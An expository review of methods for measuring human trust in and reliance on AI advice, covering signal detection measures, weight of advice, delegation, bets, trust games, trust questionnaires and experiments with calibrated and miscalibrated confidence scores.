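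Random assignment removes much of this problem within an experiment, because groups of reasonable size will have similar self-confidence on average. It doesn't help with comparisons between experiments. If novices and doctors both switch 40% of the time, they could still have very different opinions of the AI, and the same is true of equal switch rates on easy and hard questions. Researchers who record self-confidence before showing the AI's advice can at least compare people who were equally sure of their first answers.

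### Good advice, bad advice and readiness to accept

A change in a display might help people tell good advice from bad, or it might make them readier to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two. For advice, it needs the share of correct answers that people follow, *H* (for hits), and the share of wrong answers that they follow, *F* (for false alarms). It then combines them as

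$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, *d′*, is zero if people follow wrong answers as often as correct ones, and it grows as they get better at telling them apart. The second, *c*, is the criterion, and it falls as people become readier to follow advice in general.

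*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports rates that show the difference. Its 240 participants judged in one step whether used-car prices were reasonable, with an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each.

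| Display | Followed correct advice (*H*) | Followed wrong advice (*F*) | *d′* | *c* | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

The last two signal detection columns are calculated from the group rates because Mishra and colleagues did not compute them. The fuller display barely changed *d′* but made participants much more willing to accept advice. Mishra and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the rates, although the increase in following wrong advice was not statistically significant across the experiment's four groups.

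Accuracy alone would have made the results look better. It rose by five percentage points because the AI was usually right, so almost any increase in following it would have helped. If the AI had been right only half the time and participants had still followed correct and wrong advice at the rates observed in the study, accuracy would have been 55.8% with the simple display and 56.4% with the fuller one. Participants in both groups would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had accepted every verdict.

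In a one-step design, *d′* also reflects people's own knowledge. Someone who ignores the AI and judges 56% of the prices correctly will agree with 56% of its correct verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.30, about the same as the group with the simple display. In a two-step design, researchers can compute *H* and *F* from the initial disagreements only, which removes agreement by coincidence. But each person then contributes few trials, and *z* has no finite value for a rate of 0% or 100%. Clara, who never switched, would have no *d′* unless the researchers adjusted her rates.

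Trust is also harder to infer from behaviour when a question has more than two answer options, because rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the eight-option puzzles, Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, which requires participants to reject the AI's wrong answer and also find the right one. Recovery was between 16.2% and 37.5% in the three groups that saw something besides the AI's answer. These low rates don't by themselves show heavy overreliance. Participants who worked without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many people who distrusted a wrong answer would still have failed to find the right one.

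### Moving a number towards the advice

When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, people can go part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who values a car at €10,000, sees an AI estimate of €14,000 and settles on €11,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction in the formula upside down, which would give 4 for this person and no value for someone who ignored the advice. Only one of the studies in their review used the measure, since most tasks in this field ask people to pick a label.

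The fraction becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the first estimate is €13,900, the advice €14,000 and the final estimate €14,200, the weight of advice is 3. If the first estimate equals the advice, the fraction is undefined. Researchers commonly limit the values to between 0 and 1 and drop the undefined trials, but this excludes the trials where the person and the AI agreed completely.

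A mean weight of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice, or from one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it. A higher weight is not always better. If the person and the AI make independent errors of the same typical size, moving halfway gives the best estimate. If the person's errors are typically twice as large, the best weight is 0.8. An expert and a novice who both move halfway may look equally trusting, although the novice is giving the AI too little weight. Researchers can check for this problem, which also affects measures of switching, by comparing the accuracy of first estimates with the accuracy of the advice.

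### Delegating and betting

Some experiments let participants hand the decision to the AI and measure trust as the share of trials on which they do so. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learnt whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

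Because these participants saw the answer before choosing, their choice depended partly on whether that answer looked right. If an experiment hides the answer until after the choice, delegation depends more on what people expect of the system in general. In either case people compare the AI with themselves, so Farid would delegate and Erin would not. People may also delegate to save effort or to avoid blame for a mistake.

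The beliefs participants reported in this experiment give a partial check on what delegation reveals. Participants changed their stated belief after 30% of the trials on which they used the AI and 33% of those on which they didn't, so the choice to delegate was a poor guide to whether their belief was about to change. But 67.3% of reports were identical to the one before, and Biswas and colleagues point out that a participant may have changed their mind slightly and rounded to the same number. They treat belief and delegation as separate things to measure, since either could change without the other.

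A related design gives people advice only if they ask for it, sometimes at a price. Vereschak and colleagues found four papers that counted such requests. Unlike most later papers, they use "reliance" only for these requests and call following a recommendation "compliance". A request is appropriate if the advice's expected benefit exceeds its cost, and someone who never asks may just find the price too high. Two other papers timed how quickly participants accepted a recommendation and treated speed as a sign of trust, though people who are bored or in a hurry also answer quickly.

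A bet on whether the AI is right measures a person's trust in the AI separately from their confidence in their own answers. Suppose an experimenter offers Erin a choice between £10 if the AI's answer is correct and a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of £10, then raises the ticket's chance until she prefers the ticket. If she switches at 80%, she thinks the AI is about 80% likely to be right. Her attitude to risk shouldn't matter, because both options offer the same prize.

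Asking people how much they would stake on the AI's answer is simpler but doesn't have this advantage. If a bet either doubles the stake or loses it, someone who doesn't mind risk should stake everything when they think the AI is 60% likely to be right, while a cautious person who thinks it is 80% likely may stake only half.

Bets can also mismeasure belief. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, so Erin may switch to the known odds at 75% even if her belief is 80%. If she already knows the answer, her bet depends on that knowledge and not on her opinion of the AI, so experimenters who want her general opinion should take the bet before she sees the question. Of the behavioural measures, a bet of this kind comes closest to measuring trust defined as a belief that predictions are dependable, but it does not show what she would do with the prediction.

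### Sending money to a chatbot

Economists use the trust game to study trust between people, and some researchers have adapted it for AI. In the version by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, participants first talked to a chatbot and then received 100 points, which were worth money. They could send any number of points, *x*, to the AI. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the AI chose how many points, *y*, to return. The participant finished with

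$$(100 - x) + y \quad \text{points, where } 0 \le y \le 3x$$

If a participant sends 60 points, the AI receives 180. If it returns 90, the participant finishes with 130. Participants gain from sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, so the amount they send is the measure of trust.

Among 2,400 people in six countries, making the chatbot more humanlike had almost no effect on the average number of points they sent it. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences. It is unclear, however, whether the number of points sent measures trust. The instructions told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so anyone who took this literally should have expected nothing back and sent nothing. The points that people did send may reflect generosity, a taste for gambling or doubts about the instructions.

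Vereschak and colleagues advise against such games because critics have found that the games mix trust with altruism and with betrayal aversion, a stronger dislike of losing through another party's choice than through bad luck. Experimenters can estimate the altruism by adding a round in which the AI cannot return anything, so any points sent cannot be an investment.

The game is also a poor fit for studies of calibration because it tests whether people expect fair treatment, while a confidence score is about whether an answer is correct. Someone could believe every probability a weather model gives and still not know how many points the model would return in the game.

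### The correlation between actions and probabilities

In their rain experiment, Nizri and colleagues correlated the forecasts with participants' ratings of how likely they were to cancel. A high correlation means that people say they are more likely to cancel when the stated probability of rain is higher. The measure doesn't require people to act as if the more likely outcome will happen, so the couple who moved their wedding indoors need not count as distrustful.

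The correlation also depends on the range of probabilities that participants see. Suppose people's ratings equal the displayed probability plus random noise, which might come from inattention or changing moods. If the displayed probabilities have a standard deviation *s* and the noise has a standard deviation *n*, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}$$

With both at 0.25, *r* is about 0.71. Stretching the displayed probabilities so that *s* is 0.33 raises *r* to about 0.80. People respond to each number as before, and the noise is the same size, but it is now smaller relative to the range of displayed probabilities.

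Recalibrating an overconfident model narrows the range of its forecasts, which lowers the correlation. The overconfident forecaster who said 10%, 50% and 90% had a spread of 0.36, and the corrected forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% have a spread of 0.18. With noise of 0.25, the correlation would fall from 0.82 to 0.58. An experimenter who used the correlation to measure trust would conclude that recalibration had reduced trust, even though people believed both sets of forecasts equally.

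Trust is also hard to infer from the actions of people with a sharp threshold. A farmer who covers a crop whenever the chance of rain is at least 5% would cover it every day under either set of forecasts. The farmer may trust the forecasts completely, but we can't compute a correlation because the farmer's actions never vary.

Researchers can correct for the range by also reporting the slope, which is how many points the rating rises for each point of displayed probability. In the examples with noise, the slope is 1 before and after the range changes. Nizri and colleagues also tested adjusting calibrated probabilities to suit how people read them. Such an adjustment widens the range by pushing most displayed numbers towards 0% or 100%, so a higher correlation could come from the wider range, better use of the forecasts, or both.

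## Trust questionnaires and how well they match behaviour

### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most direct way to find out whether people trust a system is to ask them. A 2021 review counted 30 questionnaires on trust in technology, not including the single questions that researchers make up for their own studies. The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the scale also works for modern AI.

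Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Researchers subtract each negative statement's rating from 8, then average all 12 numbers. Someone who gives every negative statement a 2 and every other statement a 5 therefore scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4. Reversing the negative ratings also reduces the effect of a tendency to agree with everything. A person who answers 6 throughout scores 4.3, close to the midpoint of 4.

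A few of the statements have little to do with whether a prediction is likely to be right. One is about whether the system behaves "in an underhanded manner", which is hard to apply to a rain forecast. Another, "I am familiar with the system", counts towards trust, although people can be very familiar with a system they have learnt to avoid.

McGrath and colleagues gave 270 Americans a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In the bad version of the phone story, the reader had taken the assistant's top recommendation and spent six months with poor reception and too little data. In the good version, the reader was happy with the plan. Trust scores differed between the two versions by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the system. A second study of 270 people varied the system's honesty. In the dishonest version, the phone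 assistant put sponsored plans first without telling the reader. The differences in trust were again very large, at 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

The validation was an easy test of the scale, because the stories made the expected answers almost obvious. Someone who has just read about an assistant giving bad advice is unlikely to call that assistant reliable. The difference between a forecaster who says 90% and one who says 70% on the same days is much harder to notice, and the validation doesn't show that the scale would detect it.

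The scale's creators thought of trust and distrust as two ends of a single line. But when McGrath and colleagues looked for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, they found two, one made up of the negative statements and one of the rest. Two earlier analyses had found much the same. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, favour the interpretation that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. They point out that a person may use an AI willingly while double-checking its output, which would be sensible with a system that is right 80% of the time. However, the two groups may have appeared only because people respond differently to negative wording. McGrath and colleagues could not rule this out, and they still recommend a single average. Peters and Scharlau asked about trust and distrust separately in their own experiments, and the answers were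 so strongly opposed that they neither supported nor contradicted the idea of separate attitudes.

### Short forms and single questions

Researchers who want to follow trust over time can't stop participants for 12 ratings after every few decisions. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short form from the three statements that performed best. Respondents rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, scores on the short form differed between good and bad assistants and between honest and dishonest ones, as scores on the full scale did.

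The short form also appears slightly more consistent. The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r̄* between them is approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Alpha was 0.95 for the full scale and 0.97 for the short form. These values imply an average correlation between statements of about 0.61 in the full scale and 0.92 in the short form. Respondents therefore treated the short form's three statements almost as the same question, so the second and third added little information.

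Unlike the full version, the short form has no negative statements, so someone who answers 6 to everything scores 6 and looks very trusting. It also has no statement about integrity, yet scores still fell when the assistant hid its sponsors. A low score therefore doesn't show whether people think a system is incompetent or dishonest, and an overconfident model could lose people's trust for either reason.

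Many studies measure trust with one question, such as "How much do you trust the AI's advice?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, but respondents have to decide for themselves what "trust" means. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that a person who says they trust an AI tool might mean that it performs well, that they could rely on it when unsure, that it is sincere, or just that they use it. Two people with the same opinion of a system's accuracy can therefore give different answers.

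Studies are also hard to compare when researchers write their own questions, and even those who start from a standard questionnaire often change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looked at how researchers adapt the Trust in Automation Scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity.

### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

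A questionnaire might also change the behaviour that researchers want to compare it with. Psychologists have found that asking people about something can change what they do next (the question-behaviour effect). People who have just rated how wary they are of an AI might check its next answer more carefully.

In *Questioning trust in AI research* by Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), 149 people received recommendations from an AI as they judged patterns in Kandinsky Figures, which are pictures made up of simple coloured shapes. Participants answered a long or short trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of trials. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

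The result is reassuring, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. If each comparison had about 75 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one.

In an experiment by Schrills and colleagues, participants' reliance matched the AI reliability stated in the instructions, while the correlations between trust and reliance were "notably low". They conclude that their results call into question whether trust is a general predictor of reliance. In this experiment, a change in trust isn't needed to explain how people responded to the stated reliability. That figure described the AI as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a separate score for each prediction.

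### Correlations between trust and reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) published fuller figures in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Their 298 participants, recruited online, imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions, and was right about 11 of the 15 students. Half the participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's (the two-step design), and the other half saw the AI's prediction immediately. Half of each group also saw an explanation. Participants didn't learn whether their answers were right until the end, when they filled in part of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, an established measure.

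Peters and Scharlau ran four experiments with 131 people in total. In the first session, participants classified 216 images without help. They either sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, or distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones. In the second session, they classified images of the same kind with advice from a pretend AI and rated their trust in it five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

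In both studies, people who reported more trust tended to rely on the AI more, but the relationship was limited. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that both measures are roughly normally distributed. The percentage would be 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

| Study | People | Measure of reliance | Correlation with stated trust | Chance that the more trusting of two people relies more |
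|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | Agreement rate | 0.25 | 58% |
| Spillner and colleagues | 146 | Switch rate | 0.25 | 58% |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 | Agreement rate | 0.37 | 62% |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 | Switch rate | 0.43 | 64% |

These figures fit the wider literature. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and dependence, meaning what people do with a system, which other researchers often call "reliance". It found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), argues that the two are related but not closely enough for either to stand in for the other, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

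Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Trust ratings and dependence both rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A more reliable system can therefore raise a group's average trust and average reliance even if the correlation between the two across people is too low to predict a participant's reliance from their trust rating.

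### When trust and reliance move separately

In the university experiment, some factors affected either reliance on the AI or reported trust, but not both. Participants in the two-step group had about 58% higher odds of accepting the AI's wrong predictions, but overall they reported no more trust than the others. Participants who said they knew a lot about universities reported more trust but did not rely on the AI more.

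The effect of the two-step design is surprising, because people seemed to hold on to their first answers in Cohen and colleagues' pattern puzzles. Spillner and colleagues' study is the better test, because they assigned people at random and gave everyone the same 15 cases. But it relies on only four wrong predictions, and the effect might differ with others.

Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations than without them in the two-step group (3.34 and 3.20 on a five-point scale) and slightly lower in the one-step group (3.09 and 3.25). Explanations had no clear effect on reliance in either group. A researcher who had used only a questionnaire might have concluded that explanations help in one design and hurt in the other, even though people's decisions hardly changed.

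Peters and Scharlau tried to separate stated trust from behaviour over time. Their AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in three successive blocks of trials, and then 90% again. Participants' performance fell while the advice was bad and recovered fully once the advice improved. Their stated trust had changed by the end of the bad phase and did not change back.

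The paper is inconsistent about which way trust moved. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, while its results section and conclusion report the opposite. A fall in trust would be less surprising, but the printed regression coefficients seem to fit the abstract. Because the direction is uncertain, the experiment can't support the claim that people trusted the AI more after it started making mistakes.

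Performance could have recovered without any change in reliance, because someone who followed the same share of the AI's answers throughout would do worse when the advice was bad and better when it improved. Comparing the first and last phases is more useful because the advice was equally accurate in both. Participants performed about equally well in those phases, so they probably used the advice about as much at the end as at the beginning. On either reading of the trust ratings, the lasting change in self-reports came without a visible lasting change in behaviour.

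### Reasons for the low correlations

Chance explains part of the mismatch, particularly when participants make few decisions. If all 298 people in the university experiment had been equally ready to agree with the AI, at the average rate of 73.3%, their agreement rates over just 15 decisions each would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation was 0.125. On this rough calculation, only about a sixth of the variance came from lasting differences between people, so even a perfect measure of those differences would have correlated at only about 0.4 with the agreement rate. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because some students' cases were easier than others, which reduces the role of chance.

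Spillner and colleagues note that two measures of the same thing should usually correlate above 0.7, or at least 0.5, and conclude from the much lower correlation that stated trust and reliance are different things. They are probably right, but the agreement rate from 15 decisions was too noisy to correlate at 0.7 with any questionnaire. The image experiments are better evidence, because each participant made 216 decisions with advice and rated their trust five times. The correlations were higher, as expected with less noise, but stated trust still explained less than a fifth of the variation in how often people switched.

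People may also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. These differences mostly cancel out when an experiment compares large random groups. This helps explain how the scale could show such large effects of good and bad assistants even though individual ratings predict individual behaviour poorly. McGrath and colleagues also found that trust scores tended to be higher among people who trust machines in general, so a score reflects both the person and the system.

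A trust questionnaire doesn't measure people's confidence in their own answers. In a simulated warehouse task, Patton found that people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. A later experiment on detecting hostile ships showed the same relationship. Adding a question about self-confidence may therefore help predict reliance more than adding ten more statements about trust.

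Questionnaire answers can also differ from behaviour because questionnaires usually ask about a system as a whole, while people rely on one prediction at a time. This matters especially for studies of calibration. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers with high confidence, each 90% likely to be correct, and 50 with low confidence, each 50% likely to be correct. Grace at first ignores the confidence scores and accepts 35 answers of each kind. On average, 21 of these 70 answers are wrong. Then she starts to use the scores and accepts all 50 high-confidence answers and 20 of the others. She still accepts 70 answers, but on average only 15 are wrong.

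Grace now relies on the AI much more sensibly, but she still accepts 70 answers, and the AI is still right 70% of the time. If someone asks her how reliable it is, she has no reason to change her answer. Neither a questionnaire about the whole system nor an overall agreement rate would show the improvement that calibrated scores are supposed to bring.

### The case for behavioural measures

Researchers who prefer behavioural measures argue that trust is hard to quantify, that questionnaires encourage vague or polite answers, and that decisions, unlike ratings, have consequences. Nizri and colleagues gave the difficulty of quantifying trust as a reason for their behavioural measure.

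People can answer trust questions consistently. Their ratings of different statements are correlated, and the ratings respond strongly to whether the assistant is good or bad. But a rating of 5 out of 7 has no agreed meaning in terms of accuracy, so it can't be too high or too low for a system that is right 80% of the time. Researchers can therefore use ratings to test whether people trust a better system more than a worse one, but not whether trust in a single system matches its record.

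The worry about politeness is harder to assess because none of these experiments tested it. Someone answering an anonymous online survey about a made-up assistant has little reason to be polite, but an employee whose manager chose the software might answer differently. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, which can affect their decisions as well as their ratings.

The argument about consequences applies more to real decisions than to many experiments. Participants in the university study received £3 however they answered, and the students were not waiting for their help, so accepting a wrong prediction had no more consequence for them than ticking the wrong box on a questionnaire. Peters and Scharlau offered €40 in their laboratory experiments to the three people who performed best with the AI's help, so each decision mattered a little.

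The strongest reason to record behaviour is that researchers can check it against the correct answers. In the image experiments, people who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Their overall performance was slightly worse, although the evidence for this was weak. Stated trust therefore reflected readiness to accept advice rather than ability to tell good advice from bad. A display that raised everyone's trust ratings might improve or worsen their decisions, depending on how often the AI was right, and researchers could not tell which from the ratings alone.

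Some philosophers hold that genuine trust requires goodwill or a sense of obligation in whoever is trusted, so people can rely on a machine but can't really trust it. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people can trust AI, but argues that researchers should start from reliance because it is easier to define and measure, and then treat trust as a property of reliance. On his account, a person who relies on a system appropriately without putting much effort into monitoring it has a high level of trust in it.

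Ferrario's account can distinguish people whose final answers look the same. Suppose Hugo and Irene both accept 90 of an AI's 100 answers, but Hugo accepts them at a glance, while Irene looks up each one first. On Ferrario's account, Hugo trusts the AI more. Researchers could detect the difference by recording how often people open the source documents or how long they spend on each case. Time is an imperfect measure, since a slow user may be checking carefully or may have taken a break.

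### What behaviour leaves out

People often rely on systems they don't trust. The students studied by Pal and colleagues used AI despite doubting its answers, and the paper cites earlier findings that people do this particularly when they are short of time or face a difficult decision. They may do so to save mental effort or to shift responsibility for a mistake. One student interviewed also valued privacy, saying that AI makes mistakes but nobody judges you for asking it. Anyone judging that student's trust only by how often they used AI would have overestimated it.

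Self-reported trust can also differ from behaviour in larger studies. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Their review also discusses people who say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risks seem too high.

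The students' statements were consistent with their actions because they believed that AI was unreliable but still the best help available at the time. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that their ratings were wrong. It also depended on what other help they had, so someone who wants to change it needs to know what students believe as well as what they do. If students turn to AI because it is private and always available, better calibrated answers may help them spot mistakes but probably won't change how often they ask.

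The definition of reliance that Ferrario follows leads to a similar conclusion. Relying on something, under this definition, means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, which doesn't require believing that it will. A measure of reliance therefore can't also be a measure of belief, though reliance may be more useful to know.

The evidence is weaker than it looks for another claim made by supporters of questionnaires, that stated trust predicts whether people will adopt a system later. In the story studies, McGrath and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the system's recommendation. A statistical model that included trust scores along with participants' age, education, general attitudes and the version of the story explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. By comparison, a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6%.

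However, participants rated their intentions moments after rating their trust, on another seven-point scale with similar wording. Someone who has just rated an assistant as unreliable is unlikely to say they would gladly follow it. Half of the participants had also read about a bad system, which spreads out both sets of ratings. In the university experiment, everyone worked with the same AI. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for tests with real behaviour. A better test of the claim about adoption would be to measure people's trust after a first session and record weeks later who had come back to the system without being paid to.

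### Matching the measure to the question

Studies of calibrated probabilities usually ask whether people make better decisions. To find out, researchers need to record decisions that have known correct answers, which they can then analyse separately for high and low confidence scores. A trust questionnaire can't replace this, as Grace's example shows. Li and colleagues and Nizri and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between reported trust and behaviour when they varied a model's probabilities.

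Researchers can ask people directly how accurate they think a system is, for example with the question "Out of the next 100 answers, how many do you expect to be correct?" The answer is a form of self-report, but unlike a rating from 1 to 7, it can be compared with the system's actual accuracy. If a system is right 80% of the time and users expect 95 correct answers, their trust is too high by 15 percentage points. Researchers can also measure this belief by having people bet on the AI's answer, which gives them a reason to judge carefully.

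Questionnaires are more useful for learning whether people find a system acceptable or why they avoid it. Spillner and colleagues likewise recommend focusing on behaviour when the goal is effective collaboration, and including people's perceptions when usability or acceptance also matters. Doctors might reject an accurate diagnostic model because they suspect its maker has a financial interest in the results. Their decisions would show only that they rejected it. The full Trust in Automation Scale might reveal the reason because it includes statements about deception and integrity, while the three-statement form would show only that trust was low.

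One or three questions are the practical choice for tracking changes in trust during a long session, and the Lübeck experiment suggests that asking them does not change behaviour much. Researchers can add one question about self-confidence at the same time. They also need enough decisions between ratings to estimate reliance precisely. At an agreement rate of around 73%, about 130 decisions reduce the typical sampling error to four percentage points.

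## Experiments that compare calibrated with miscalibrated confidence

### Early studies of displayed confidence

The first experiments on confidence scores tested whether people respond to a score at all, not whether its calibration matters. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials, participants made 40 predictions in a two-step design, with feedback after each one. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, so nobody saw misleading scores.

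When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often if it was below 60%, than when they saw no scores. Without the scores, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. However, the scores did not make their final answers significantly more accurate.

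Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had too little knowledge of their own to add. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than participants at every confidence level. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the more accurate model will be right in most disagreements at every confidence level. A user who has only the score to go on should therefore always switch, and even a perfectly calibrated score can't show people when to keep their own answers. The sample was also small, with 36 people in each half, so the experiment would often have missed an improvement of less than about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

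In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) ran a much larger experiment, in which 1,224 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Some participants saw confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw scores between 80% and 100% for the same predictions. The researchers also told some participants that the model had been 60% accurate on earlier data and others that it had been 90% accurate, and repeated this figure beside every prediction.

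Some of the models in the experiment were badly miscalibrated, although the experiment was not about calibration. In the first 20 tasks, half the groups worked with a model that was right 55% of the time. When that model gave high scores, it was overconfident by at least 25 percentage points. The other groups worked with a model that was right 95% of the time, and when it gave low scores, it was underconfident by at least 15 percentage points.

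With the 55% model, people who saw high confidence scores judged its predictions to be 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct than people who saw low scores did, but they switched to the model's answer only slightly more often (0.15 standard deviations; the 95% confidence interval, −0.01 to 0.31, includes zero). With the 95% model, the scores had no clear effect on switching. Neither comparison showed an effect on reported trust. In the supplementary analysis by Rechkemmer and Yin, the level of confidence explains about 11% of the variation in people's belief that predictions were correct and essentially none in their trust ratings.

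The trust result is less solid than the sample size suggests. Participants rated their trust only at the end, looking back on both halves of the experiment. By then they had learnt how accurate the model had been on the first 20 tasks, which could have outweighed any effect of the scores. The accuracy that the researchers announced at the start did affect the ratings. Among people with the 55% model, announcing 90% accuracy instead of 60% raised reported trust by 0.37 standard deviations. The announced accuracy may have mattered more than the scores because both it and the trust question concerned the model as a whole.

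### Scores ten points too low or too high

In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that users' self-confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence (*As Confidence Aligns*). Several of the same researchers tested miscalibration directly in two experiments with 252 online participants.

Participants had to decide whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people were right 65.1% of the time. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. Guo and colleagues' results show that a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy is realistic for an image classifier.

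In the first experiment, each group had 42 people, who practised on ten photographs, rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7, and then classified 30 more photographs. They never learnt which answers were correct. The adoption rate in the table is a switch rate, and the next two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that people who changed an answer changed it to the AI's.

| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 photos | Correct answers lost, per 100 photos | Gain in accuracy (points) | Trust in predictions (1–7) |
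|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 11.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.99 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 18.9 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 5.17 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 18.7 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 5.22 |

Miscalibration in either direction reduced participants' accuracy by about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 9 points for the underconfident AI and about 1 to 8 for the overconfident one. If each group started near 65%, people with the calibrated AI finished at about 77%, well above what they or the AI achieved alone. Unlike the participants in the census study, they evidently had information that the AI lacked. But the AI's mistakes were scripted, so they didn't have to fall on photographs that people also find hard, whereas a real model's might.

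People with the underconfident AI missed many chances to correct a wrong answer. Those with the overconfident AI switched answers more often than the calibrated group, but they corrected no more mistakes and gave up more correct answers.

People may compare the AI's score with their own confidence, which would explain this result. Suppose Jonas is 75% sure that a photograph shows Chicago, and the AI says New York. He keeps his answer if the AI states 70% confidence and switches if it states 80%. The extra switches that overconfidence produces would then come from people who were already fairly sure, many of whom were right. The score must also have had a stronger effect than any boost to self-confidence of the kind that Li and colleagues describe, because people who felt surer of themselves should have switched less.

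The paper reports a "disuse rate" of 73% for the calibrated group. This rate is a share of all the AI's correct answers, including those that participants had already given themselves, so it does not mean that people rejected most of the correct advice. The paper also reports that misuse and disuse fully account for the lower accuracy in a mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing how one thing leads to another. That result is close to being true by definition, since accuracy could hardly change in this task unless people switched to right or wrong answers.

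### Trust ratings and noticing miscalibration

The average trust ratings in the three groups were within a quarter of a point of each other on the seven-point scale, and the differences were not statistically significant. The same was true for ratings of trust in the AI's confidence scores and in its overall capability. But adoption differed by 29 percentage points, or about 1.3 standard deviations, between the underconfident and overconfident groups, so a researcher with only the questionnaires would have missed the effect of ten points of miscalibration.

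But trust may have differed slightly between the groups. Trust in the predictions was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for the overconfident AI than for the underconfident one, and with 42 people in a group, the experiment would often have missed a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after a short practice, before the 30 main photographs, so their trust was measured earlier than their adoption rates.

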